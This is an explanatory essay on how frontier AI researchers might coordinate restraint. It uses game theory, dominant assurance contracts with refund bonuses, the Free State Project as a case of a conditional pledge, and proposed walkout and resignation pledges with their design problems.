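# How AI researchers could hold back together: conditional pledges, oaths, licences and protected channels

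## Why is it hard for AI researchers to hold back on their own?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general AI models. Many of their staff have doubts about this work, and in July 2026 more than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement asking the US government to support international tools for pacing AI development. Restraint means declining, delaying or limiting one's own work on a technology because of the harm it may do. A researcher can practise it alone by turning down a job, asking for another project or resigning, but a lone researcher can seldom change what the company builds. This is partly because of how companies divide the work, and partly because each person's best choice depends on what colleagues choose.

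### Divided work and the problem of many hands

Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people and divide the technical work finely among them. LinkedIn listed 10,473 people at OpenAI, 10,219 at Google DeepMind and 5,567 at Anthropic on July 28, 2026, according to a tally that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Those totals include recruiters and salespeople. The July statement's signatory list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied, shows how the technical work is split. Some signers work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, which has separate leads for data and for computing systems. Others work on reinforcement learning, which trains the model further by rewarding good answers, on the infrastructure that keeps thousands of chips running, or on evaluations, the tests of what a model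 can do. Someone who filters training data doesn't decide how the company will use the finished model, and someone who writes tests for dangerous abilities needs other people to act on the results.

Ethicists call the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues later defined the problem more strictly in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, as arising when one can reasonably hold the collective responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual in it responsible (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book).

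*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning, where several groups may share each step from framing the problem to monitoring the deployed model, and where the product often depends on software that other organisations wrote. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews by David Widder and Dawn Nafus which suggest that people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may overlook harm elsewhere in the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that responsibility inside a single company can be shared so widely that nobody is answerable for a bad outcome.

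In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that "If I don't do it, someone else will" doesn't free a person from blame. The claim is often true in a large organisation, because employers can replace one person with another. But if it excused one employee, it would also excuse every possible replacement, and no one would be responsible for anything the organisation does. Thompson proposes counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. By that test, an engineer who helps to train a harmful model can't be excused on the grounds that someone else would have taken the job.

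Even if the engineer leaves, the harm may still happen. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. One respondent who refused a contract reported that "the company hired someone else". The exceptions came from small or shaky projects. One interviewee had been the only competent software developer on a team and doubted that the team could deploy anything afterwards. Another heard that the client had cancelled the work. Hundreds of specialists work on a frontier model, so few of them would be that hard to replace.

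*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, following van de Poel and Sjoerd Zwart, distinguishes two forms of the problem of many hands. In the backward-looking form, something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible. In the forward-looking form, people can achieve something only by acting together. Researchers who want to hold back face the forward-looking problem, which game theory describes better than the theory of blame does.

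### Two researchers, two different games

A group faces a collective action problem when it would gain if enough members acted, but each member has reason not to act alone. Social scientists have typically reserved the term for dilemmas in which short-term self-interest conflicts with the group's longer-term interest. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* proposes a wider definition that includes other coordination problems. The distinction has practical consequences for AI researchers, which a table of two people's choices can show.

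Suppose researchers A and B work on the same model, and each can continue or refuse. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. A higher number means the researcher prefers that outcome, taking into account pay, career and any concern for the public.

| | B refuses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 4, 4 | 0, T |
| A continues | T, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both refuse, the company has to change course, and each gets a payoff of 4. If both continue, the project goes ahead and each gets 3. A researcher who refuses alone gets 0, because the project goes ahead anyway and they may lose their job. A researcher who continues while the other refuses gets T, so refusing when the other refuses is the better choice only if T is below 4.

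When T is 3, the table matches an example of a stag hunt, or assurance game, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each researcher prefers to refuse if the other does. Both refusing and both continuing are stable outcomes, and although both researchers prefer joint refusal, they can still end up continuing. If A thinks B will refuse with probability p, refusing gives A an average of 4p, while continuing gives 3 whatever B does, so A does better to refuse only if p is above three quarters. If A thinks B is equally likely to refuse or continue, A should continue, even though both would be happier if both refused.

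Here the researchers lack only trust in one another, but they may need a great deal of it. Suppose A's refusal succeeds only if ten colleagues also refuse, and A gives each a 90 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is then about 35 percent. To raise it to 75 percent, A would have to be about 97 percent sure of each colleague.

If T is instead 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. T might be that high because the researcher who stays gets the promotion and the credit, and also enjoys whatever safety the colleague's sacrifice has brought. If B refuses, A gets 5 by continuing and 4 by refusing. If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and 0 by refusing. A therefore prefers to continue in either case, and so does B, so they get 3 each when they could have had 4 each by both refusing. Better information doesn't help, because A would continue even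 if certain that B was going to refuse.

Changing the payoffs helps, for example by subtracting a penalty from the payoff of anyone who continues. A penalty above 1 brings T below 4, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where the researchers need only trust each other to refuse. A penalty above 3 makes refusing the better choice whatever the other person does. A reward of the same size for refusing has the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who deal with each other repeatedly can punish today's defection by withholding cooperation tomorrow, so the penalty needn't come from a court or a regulator. Colleagues who expect to meet again at the next company have some of this power over each other.

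A prisoner's dilemma is easy to confuse with an assurance game, because in both everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. In July 2026 the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the AI companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" on those grounds. Showing that it is one would require evidence that a company would race ahead even if it knew its rivals had stopped. The same caution applies to individual staff. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote of a global slowdown, "We can't do this unless everyone does," which fits someone who would gladly stop if others did. The workforce probably contains people in both positions.

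In larger groups, a refusal may also achieve nothing until it reaches a threshold, the number of participants it needs to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 25 people who support a proposal that needs 13 votes. One supporter's vote makes a difference only if exactly 12 others vote. A supporter who doesn't know how many others will vote may reason that their own vote is useless if too few do and unnecessary if enough do. If everyone reasons this way, nobody votes. A researcher deciding whether to join a refusal can reason the same way, even when the benefit of success would far outweigh the burden of taking part.

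A and B face a collective action problem only if both would rather stop together than continue together, and researchers disagree on whether restraint is wise at all. Some doubt that it would slow AI much, because others could easily replace those who refuse, and some fear the effects of a slowdown. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, signed the July statement while warning that deliberate pacing "could do more harm than good if done without proper care".

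### Ignorance, fear and temptation

The table shows three obstacles: researchers don't know what their colleagues think, they fear acting alone, and they are tempted to let others make the sacrifices.

Ignorance of each other's views keeps p low, because researchers who would all refuse together may each think they are the only one with doubts. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote in a comment on the July statement that coordination becomes possible once people at the various companies can see that the others also want to slow down. People's ordinary behaviour at work gives few clues to their doubts. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey of 421 developers, written up by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current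 company, yet 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool that surveils citizens. Someone who saw only the finished features would badly underestimate the regret. The survey shows how private doubts could stay hidden, but as reported it doesn't cover what developers believe about each other, so we can't tell from it how often they misjudge their colleagues.

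One engineer whom Widder and colleagues interviewed used the employer's staff directory and intranet to find others with similar concerns, and started reading and discussion groups. Another, who had no such colleagues, felt "kind of like an outcast".

Researchers fear the outcome scored 0 in the table, which is refusing alone. People interviewed by Widder and colleagues talked about dependants, medical conditions and lost references. One explained that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie the right to stay in the United States to a job, often have to find new work within a very short period or leave the country. Another raised a concern while working in the aid sector, and a director told them that the sector was small and their career in it was more or less over. The study recruited people who already had ethical concerns, mostly outside the frontier AI companies, so it can't show how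 common such experiences are, but it does show what kinds of harm the 0 represents. Reducing that harm would also mean that researchers need less trust in each other before refusing. If a researcher who refuses alone gets 2 instead of 0 in the assurance game, A should refuse once p passes one half, rather than three quarters.

Temptation is the case where T exceeds 4, which means that a researcher would keep working even after enough colleagues had stopped, to enjoy the result without giving anything up. Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers will "turn your head to a lot of things" for a seven-figure income. But high pay may simply be another source of fear, because it raises the cost of refusing whether or not colleagues refuse too. It also lets people save, and several respondents in the study by Widder and colleagues said that savings had made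 it easier to act. Neither study tested for temptation in this sense, and the evidence for it among AI researchers is weaker than the evidence for fear.

Few of the engineers tried to get round these obstacles together. One interviewee thought collective ultimatums work better than individual ones, because management may decide that it can't do without a large share of its staff. Only one of the 21 brought up unionisation. That person had tried some organising, "but unfortunately, I was doing that alone."

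### Five families of mechanism

People have devised five broad kinds of mechanism that could help, and each suits some of the obstacles better than others.

A conditional pledge is a promise to act once stated conditions are met, such as a certain number of colleagues making the same promise. It addresses fear because no signer has to act before the others have committed, and a running count of signers can also reduce ignorance.

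A protected channel is a way to report concerns with legal or contractual protection against retaliation. It again mainly addresses fear. Some designs also address ignorance by keeping each report confidential until enough matching ones arrive, so that people find their allies before they expose themselves.

Labour organisation, which includes unions and less formal joint action by employees, reduces fear by spreading the consequences of a refusal over many people. In the United States, the law also protects some joint action over working conditions from retaliation. A group that can discipline or shame members who abandon a joint refusal can also somewhat reduce the temptation to do so.

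A professional oath is a solemn promise by members of an occupation to follow stated ethical duties. It carries no penalty on its own, but it counters temptation through conscience and reputation. If people swear it publicly, colleagues also learn something about each other's values.

An occupational licence is a legal permission that a person must hold to practise, and someone who breaks its code can lose it. The threat of losing it is the most direct answer to a prisoner's dilemma, because it lowers the payoff from continuing. It may also ease researchers' fear of holding back, if the code requires them to refuse and also binds anyone the employer might hire instead. *Climate Change and Professional Responsibility* argues for a similar code for engineers, which might require more of them than the law does. It observes that debate about climate change usually weighs individual action against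 government action and overlooks the professions in between.

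## How does a promise that binds only when enough others sign work?

An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough people sign to reach a stated threshold, so nobody has to act alone. In the payoff table for two researchers, refusing alone gets 0. With a promise to refuse that took effect only if both signed, a lone signer would carry on working and get 3 instead. A researcher could then sign safely without trusting the other.

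Economists developed the idea as a way to pay for public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, credits E. R. Brubaker with an early version from 1975 and explains the contract with the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a river. A lower dike would be useless. Like the two researchers, residents may fear that their effort will be wasted, and may also be tempted to free ride, meaning to enjoy the benefit while leaving the work to others.

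The mayor can deal with the fear of wasted effort by inviting volunteers to the town hall and starting work only if enough of them turn up. But anyone who expects enough neighbours to turn up still has a reason to stay at home.

### Signing, case by case

Suppose N people can sign a contract to act, and the action succeeds if at least k of them take part. Success is worth v to each of the N people, including those who did nothing. Each participant loses c by taking part, where c is less than v. The contract binds the signers only if at least k people sign. One person's payoff then depends on how many of the others sign.

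| Others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
|---|---|---|
| k − 2 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| exactly k − 1 | v − c | 0 |
| k or more | v − c | v |

If fewer than k − 1 others sign, the promise doesn't bind, so a person who signs loses nothing and changes nothing. If exactly k − 1 others sign, one more signature decides whether the action succeeds. If k or more others sign, the action will succeed anyway, and a person who stays out gets the whole benefit without bearing c.

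That temptation exists only when k is smaller than N. If the contract needs everyone, the others can never reach the threshold by themselves, so signing is never worse than not signing and is sometimes better. If k is below N, signing is worthwhile on average only when

v × P(exactly k − 1 others sign) > c × P(at least k − 1 others sign),

where P means probability. Put another way, if the contract would trigger with this person's signature, the chance that it would have failed without it has to be greater than c/v. With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 80, that chance must be above 80 percent. Someone who acts without a contract needs even more confidence, because they pay c whether or not enough others join.

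The contract doesn't rule out failure either. If nobody else signs and the threshold is two or more, one signature changes nothing, so nobody has a reason to go first. Tabarrok counts more than 33 million stable outcomes in a game where all 25 people must sign, and the town gets its dike in only one of them. If signing takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, only two stable outcomes remain, one in which everyone signs and one in which nobody does. But that effort also makes pessimism more dangerous, because it gives a resident who expects failure a reason to stay home, which helps cause the failure.

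Fundraising campaigns have the same weakness. Many set a provision point, the smallest total that will pay for the project, and return the money if donations fall short. According to *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*, the economists Bagnoli and Lipman showed in 1989 that such a campaign can settle in two ways. Donations may exactly cover the cost, with nobody paying more than the project is worth to them, or they may fall so far short that no single donor would gain by filling the gap.

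### Paying the signers when the contract fails

In Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, a sponsor promises to pay each signer a bonus, b, if too few people sign. The bonus changes only one number in the table, but it removes the outcome in which nobody signs.

| Others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| k − 2 or fewer | b | 0 | Sign |
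| exactly k − 1 | v − c | 0 | Sign |
| k or more | v − c | v | Don't sign |

If the contract needs everyone, the bottom row can't occur, and signing is the best choice whatever the others do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy, which gives the contract its name. The bonus can be very small, as long as it exceeds any cost of signing. If everyone reasons this way, they all sign and the sponsor never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which can prevent a bank run and so never needs to be kept.

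If the contract needs only k of the N people to sign, signing is no longer dominant, because someone who expects k others to sign does better by staying out. Expecting the contract to fail still doesn't make it fail, since anyone who expects that can sign and collect the bonus. If no one chooses at random, the stable outcomes are those in which exactly k people sign and the rest free ride. But the contract gives them no way to decide who signs.

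Signing is again the best choice, whatever others do, if the sponsor can keep non-signers from enjoying the result, for example by closing a bridge to them. A group that holds back from a dangerous technology can't do this, because any safety it creates also protects the people who kept working on the technology.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a project that is worth $100 to each person and asks each for $80. Suppose that all ten people in a group must sign for the project to go ahead, and that those who sign get a $10 bonus if anyone refuses. If the other nine sign, the tenth person gains $20 by signing and nothing by refusing. If any of the others refuses, that person gains $10 by signing and nothing by refusing. Each person therefore does better by signing, whatever the others do.

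Now suppose six signatures are enough. If four or fewer neighbours sign, signing is worth $10 and refusing is worth nothing. If exactly five sign, signing is worth $20 and refusing is worth nothing. But if six or more sign, signing is worth $20 and refusing is worth $100, so a person who expects most of the neighbours to sign should refuse.

The bonus can still help a great deal. Suppose all ten people sign with the same probability, and that this probability settles where signing and refusing pay equally well on average. Without a bonus, one such probability is about 25 percent, and the six or more signatures needed to trigger the contract then occur only about 2 percent of the time. (Nobody signing at all is also stable.) With the $10 bonus, the probability rises to about 43 percent and the contract triggers about 21 percent of the time, which is roughly ten times as often but still means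 it usually fails.

Another worry, raised by a commenter on *the economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, is that some people would pledge only in the hope of collecting the bonus and might even try to sabotage the project. A version of this occurs in Tabarrok's model when the project costs each signer more than it is worth to them. In the stable outcomes, exactly k − 1 people sign and all of them collect the bonus, though they risk having to pay if one more person signs.

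Somebody also has to fund the bonuses. A fundraiser can sometimes recover the money by setting the target a little above the project's cost. A pledge to refuse work raises no money, so its sponsor would need a donor. Offering bonuses might at least signal the sponsor's confidence. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them.

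### Experiments with refund bonuses

In the first laboratory test, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) found that people responded to the bonuses as the theory predicts, but with systematic deviations. *Making Markets Work Better* cites the experiment as evidence that bonuses increase the supply of public goods. By contrast, *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* describes the results as generally showing no significant improvement over refunds alone, except in some settings and periods.

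Later experiments found larger effects. For *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021), Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas put students at Purdue University into groups of ten and gave each group two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student knew only what the project was worth to them, which was between 20 and 100, and everyone could watch the total rise. If the project fell short, all the students got their money back, and for some projects they also got a 20 percent bonus, either on every pledge or only on pledges from the first minute. The paper draws on 280 students, including those who tried several other kinds of bonus.

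| Bonus | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86 |
| 20% on all pledges | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29 |
| 20% on early pledges only | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 50 |

Both bonuses beat the plain refund by more than chance would easily explain, but the difference between the two bonuses could be due to chance. The early bonus had a practical advantage, though. When students could earn a bonus at any time, many waited to see what others would do. Half of the campaigns that got close enough for one person to complete the total did so only in the last ten seconds or so, which left little time to sort out who would pay.

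Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly rarely recovered. Cason and colleagues quote Benjamin Franklin's advice to first ask the people who are sure to give, then show their names to the undecided. A pledge with a public count of signers works in a similar way.

Those students could give any amount, whereas a person either signs a pledge or doesn't. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes another experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas that is closer to a pledge. Each participant owned an asset and chose whether to accept an offer for it. The sale went through only if several owners accepted, and those who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, owners who could get a bonus made 35 percent more sales and reached the threshold nearly twice as often as those who couldn't.

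The refund on its own may matter less than the theory suggests. In another laboratory game, *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) found that people gave only slightly more on average when they automatically got their money back if the group missed the threshold. But almost all the groups reached it, and contributions did some good even below it, so people risked less by giving.

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2014 researchers sent 2,000 letters to addresses in Rhode Island, asking for money to delay the hay harvest on a ten-acre field so that bobolinks, a declining songbird, could nest there. Protecting a field cost around $5,000. Some letters promised that if the campaign failed, anyone who had given enough would receive $20 or $40. According to *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts*, 66 people gave a total of $4,377, and the bonus made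 no significant difference to whether people took part. With so few donors, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Some people told the researchers that they hadn't expected such an offer, and others may wonder why a charity would pay them if its campaign failed.

None of these studies involved sacrifices like losing a job. In the 2021 experiment, a project worth 100 experimental dollars to a student was worth $2 in real money. More importantly, the students couldn't withdraw a pledge once they had made it. The experiments show that bonuses can persuade people to sign, but not whether people keep a promise they could break.

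### After the trigger: the Free State Project

The trigger is the event or count that turns a conditional pledge into a present obligation. Once it is met, a signer who can't be forced to act must decide whether to keep the promise. If exactly k people signed and the others all keep their word, breaking the promise would make the action fail, so the signer does better by keeping it. But if more than k signed, one person can drop out, save c and still enjoy the benefit. In the example with six signatures, dropping out would save $80, so a penalty would have to exceed $80 to remove the temptation. A signer who expects many of the others to break their word also has little reason to take a costly action that they expect to fail.

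The Free State Project tested this on a large scale. In 2001 Jason Sorens, then a doctoral student at Yale, proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to one small state to influence its politics. Participants chose New Hampshire in 2003. Signers promised to move once 20,000 people had made the same promise, and on February 3, 2016, the organisation announced that it had reached that number. The signers then had five years to move (Motherboard, 2016), and more than 2,000 people had already done so.

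Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 20,000 kept their promise. In March 2026 the Concord Monitor reported the organisation's own estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 participants had moved in the 25 years since the project began. Even if all of them had been among the original 20,000, only 30 to 50 percent of the signers would have moved. The true share is probably lower, because the estimate also counts any participants who joined after the trigger. InDepthNH reported an earlier estimate by the project's executive director, Eric Brakey, that 3,000 to 7,000 current residents had come with the project.

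The effect of the trigger itself must be smaller still. If all 2,000 early movers were signers, at most about 8,000 of the other 18,000 signers moved after the trigger, and some of those might have moved without it.

A smaller pledge had a similar result. Reason's *Free State Update* reported that, while the main count was still growing, the project recruited a "First 1000" who agreed to move within two years, whatever happened to the larger pledge. The Free State Project's *Our History* credits that campaign with 1,000 signers and over 400 movers. It appears that more than half of the signers didn't move, even though they had volunteered to go early.

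Several things probably weakened the main pledge. The earliest signers waited more than a decade for the trigger, long enough to change jobs, start families or lose interest. Breaking the promise carried no formal penalty. One version of the pledge on the Free State Project's website is a "solemn intent to move" and a promise to work for limited government after arriving. The organisation also stopped keeping close track of who moved, so a signer who stayed at home was unlikely to be challenged about it. In the April 2026 newsletter *I Am a Free Stater. Are You?*, the project's director, Brakey, writes that after the trigger the organisation largely stopped issuing numbers to people who moved, and that the pledge fell out of wide use.

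The project still brought thousands of people to New Hampshire, and some of them now hold office there, including the majority leader of the state's House of Representatives. It could succeed in part because each additional voter or candidate was useful, however many others came. A shortfall does more harm to a strike or a mass resignation. If 1,000 people sign because the action needs 1,000, but only 400 take part, those 400 may lose their jobs and achieve nothing.

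### Promises that enforce themselves

Crowdfunding largely avoids this problem because donors decide only once, before they know the outcome. They pledge money during the campaign, and the platform collects it only if the total reaches the target. The Rhode Island researchers went further and asked donors to post a cheque for the full amount at the start. Tabarrok's model assumes that the sponsor is bound in the same way and must pay the bonuses if the contract fails, just as a lottery must pay out its prizes.

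The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact uses legislation in a similar way. Each US state that joins passes a law giving its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The arrangement takes effect only once the member states hold a majority of the electoral votes, 270 out of 538. State officials would then be carrying out an existing law rather than deciding whether to honour an old promise. A later legislature could still repeal the law, but only openly, through a vote.

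People can hand over money in advance, and states can pass laws in advance, on the condition that others do the same, but nobody can move house or leave a job that way. Signers could instead leave a deposit that they lose if they break their word. To remove the temptation completely, the deposit would have to exceed what they would lose by keeping it. Signers might be able to afford that if they promise to skip a day's work, but few could put down several years' salary. Reputation can provide some of the same incentive if the names are public and somebody checks who followed through.

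### How high to set the threshold

A low threshold is easy to reach, but it may commit people to an action too small to work. A high threshold protects them from that but may never be met. Suppose 100 people could sign, and each does so independently with a probability of one half. The chance of meeting the threshold is about 98 percent if it is set at 40 signatures, 54 percent at 50, and only 3 percent at 60.

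The best threshold depends on how the effect grows with the number of people who act. If each person adds the same amount, as in the Free State Project, a low threshold makes sense. About 49 people would act on average with a threshold of 40, counting cases where too few sign as zero, compared with fewer than two with a threshold of 60. But if the action achieves nothing with fewer than 60 people, a threshold of 40 would usually lead around 50 people to make a pointless sacrifice. The organiser would do better to keep the threshold at 60 and try to make more people willing to sign.

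The threshold affects how willing people are to sign. A person who fears joining a small and useless protest will sign more readily if the threshold is high, and a high threshold also makes each signature more likely to be decisive. In the example with the $10 bonus, raising the requirement from six people to all ten made signing the best choice for everyone. But real groups contain people who disagree, forget or never read the message. Even if each person has a 95 percent chance of signing, all 100 people in a group will sign less than 1 percent of the time.

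Tabarrok works out the best threshold for a sponsor who wants to maximise profit when people value the project differently and keep their valuations private. It is slightly above the number of people the sponsor expects to sign, because each signer is then most likely to be decisive and has the least room to free ride. If valuations are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, the sponsor should require about half of a large group to sign, and the threshold will be met about half the time. If valuations are close together, it can be best to require everyone. A group seeking restraint isn't trying to make a profit, so it should also weigh how much the action would achieve with each number of signers.

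The threshold would also need to allow for broken promises. If an action needs 60 people and only 40 percent of signers are likely to follow through, the threshold should be 150 signatures. If only 100 people could sign, no threshold would be high enough, and the organiser would have to make the promise more binding.

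## Would a conditional walkout pledge by AI researchers hold?

Several people have proposed conditional pledges for the staff of frontier AI companies. The proposals differ in how many people must sign, what would trigger the pledge and what signers would then have to do. Nobody seems to have launched one, so the best clues to whether a pledge would hold are the proposed designs, what signers would lose, and a few days in 2023 when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave.

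### What signers would promise

The most detailed plan, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, appeared in May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI. Its author took the idea partly from biologists who agreed not to create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. An organiser would first survey staff at the frontier companies, asking whether they would sign any version of a pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. If enough were willing, the organiser would build a secure website to collect signatures. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company signed. The author leaves N and K open.

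Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The organiser would keep the names confidential unless the pledge triggered, but would publish a running count for each company under a label such as "Org. A".

A signer could walk away without resigning by taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and refusing everything except safety projects. Someone on approved leave risks much less than someone who openly refuses an assignment. But if hundreds of people asked for leave in the same week, managers would probably turn most of them down.

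The proposed survey would be useful on its own. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which the plan cites, 73 percent of the AI researchers who responded had substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons, but that figure doesn't show what they would give up or how many colleagues they would want to join them. The author also thinks a failed pledge would help the case for regulation, by showing that researchers are reluctant to act and so that the industry can't regulate itself. Politicians might not read it that way, because a low count could equally mean that staff weren't worried, feared their employers or didn't trust the website.

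Another proposal from 2026 is a shared resignation contract, in which staff would all promise to resign if their employer crossed certain red lines. A third party would hold the signatures in confidence, tell the employer how many people had signed, and judge whether the company had crossed a line. The contract is meant as a deterrent. If managers believe the threat, they won't cross the lines and nobody will have to resign.

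An earlier online comment proposed a version of the dominant assurance contract, which pays signers a bonus if too few people sign. If at least 90 percent of the engineers at each of several named companies signed by the end of 2024, they would all quit. Otherwise each signer would receive $500.

The bonus could easily backfire. Almost everyone would expect the contract to miss a 90 percent threshold, so some engineers would sign only for the $500. If enough of them did, the contract would trigger by accident and call on people to leave who had never meant to. A larger bonus would attract more of these signers. The bonus also would not help sincere signers if the contract triggered and they lost their jobs, because the sponsor pays only if the contract fails and everyone stays employed.

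### Seven companies at once

The May plan provisionally lists seven frontier companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently has an even chance of reaching N signatures, the chance that all seven reach it is 0.5 to the seventh power, which is less than 1 percent. The table compares the rule that requires all seven with one that requires only five.

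| Chance that each company reaches N | All seven reach N | At least five reach N |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 75% | 13% | 76% |
| 90% | 48% | 97% |

For the pledge to have an even chance of triggering, each company would need about a 91 percent chance of reaching N, assuming the companies are independent. The real odds would be better, because a frightening accident could bring in signatures at every company at once. But the pledge can never be more likely to trigger than the least willing company is to reach N.

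Staff at the Chinese companies might well be the least willing to join. The plan's author notes that they could face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs, and that China has fewer precedents for this kind of collective action. If the five American and British workforces each had a 90 percent chance of reaching N and the two Chinese ones each had a 10 percent chance, the pledge would trigger about 0.6 percent of the time. Without the Chinese companies, it would trigger about 59 percent of the time.

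But engineers may be reluctant to quit if the pledge leaves out rival companies. In replies to the 90 percent proposal, one commenter suggested that engineers at each company see their own employer as more responsible than its rivals. Anthropic's engineers may feel that quitting would hand the lead to OpenAI, and Google DeepMind's may feel the same about Meta. A pledge that covers every company would address this worry, because no rival would keep working, but it would also give a veto to the workforce least worried about safety.

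The length of the stoppage also matters. A commenter on the May plan compared the companies' models on an index of AI capabilities and estimated that Meta and xAI were two to five months behind the leaders. On that estimate, Meta and xAI would have time to overtake the leading companies if staff there stopped work for a year and their own staff did not. A two-month stoppage might end before that happened, but it would give governments and safety researchers very little extra time. An organiser could perhaps start with a short stoppage at four or five companies and ask for a longer one only if others joined.

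### Counting people who want to stay hidden

A fixed number of signatures represents a different share of the workforce at each company. Going by the LinkedIn totals from July 2026, 500 signers would be about 5 percent of OpenAI's workforce and 9 percent of Anthropic's. If most signers worked in sales or policy, the pledge would trigger without taking many people away from training models. The organiser could count only technical staff, but would then have to check each signer's role as well as their employer, and so would hold more information that could expose them.

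The usual way to check where someone works is to email their work address, but the company may be able to see the message. The May plan has no risk-free way to do this check. The survey has the same problem. It would probably need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research on people, and the board would want to know how the organiser planned to protect respondents.

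Many staff want this protection. On July 28, 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (nearly a quarter) were anonymous, even though the statement asked them to give up nothing. More might want anonymity if they were promising to stop work.

Blind signatures, which let a checker certify a message without reading it, could help with part of the problem. The checker could confirm that someone worked at OpenAI and certify a sealed token, which that person could later submit with a pledge from another account. The checker would know who had asked for a token but not who had signed the pledge. If survey respondents also needed tokens, asking for one would reveal little. Signers would still have to trust whoever held their names until the pledge was triggered.

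Weak checks, on the other hand, could let pranksters or hostile outsiders add false signatures and set off the pledge before enough real people are ready.

Published counts can also expose signers. If one count jumped a day after a scandal at Meta, readers could guess which label was Meta's. Rounding the counts and updating them once a month would make this harder, but signers, who need to plan for months without work, would know less about how close the pledge was to triggering.

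Signers would also need a way to withdraw. Under the May plan, they could do so if their circumstances changed and would be expected to if they left the company, since otherwise the count would slowly fill with people who no longer worked there. But the option to withdraw would also let people sign while the threshold was far away and pull out as it came close, which might set off more withdrawals.

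One compromise would be a confirmation period. Once N people at every company had signed, signers would have, say, two weeks to confirm in private, and the pledge would trigger only if N people at each company did so. Those with second thoughts could withdraw without breaking a public promise, and the final count would be a better guide to how many would stop work. But two weeks is enough time for a company to find out and respond, and for each signer to reconsider whether the others could manage without them.

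A pledge that takes years to gather enough signatures may come too late. *AI safety has 12 months left* points out that the threat to leave works only if it creates a problem the company can't solve another way. AI is taking over more of the research, so a walkout by N researchers that would disrupt a company today might not disrupt it a year from now.

### Red lines and their loopholes

The May plan's trigger is a count reaching N, so nobody has to decide whether AI has become too dangerous. But the count might reach N before there is cause for alarm, or still fall short once there is. The resignation contract instead ties the trigger to the company's conduct, so someone has to write the red lines and judge whether the company has crossed them.

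The conditions for a walkout are hard to write even if the company acts in good faith. Few people would give up their shares over a minor lapse in a safety test, so managers wouldn't believe a threat to resign over one. They would believe a threat to resign over a catastrophe, but by then it would be too late for resigning to help.

An employer acting in bad faith could do much of what the signers feared and still argue that it hadn't met the pledge's condition. Suppose staff promise to resign if the company releases a model that fails its own safety tests. The company could keep the model unreleased and use it to build the next one. It could also make the tests easier, or give the model to a few large customers and call this a trial.

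Google's dealings with DeepMind show how little a formal commitment can achieve. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) that DeepMind built. According to Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, the board's members included Google's co-founder Larry Page, and it met in 2015 and never again. A red line that only required Google to set up an ethics board would not have been crossed, because Google did set one up. A better red line would have required regular meetings, members from outside the company and the power to stop a project.

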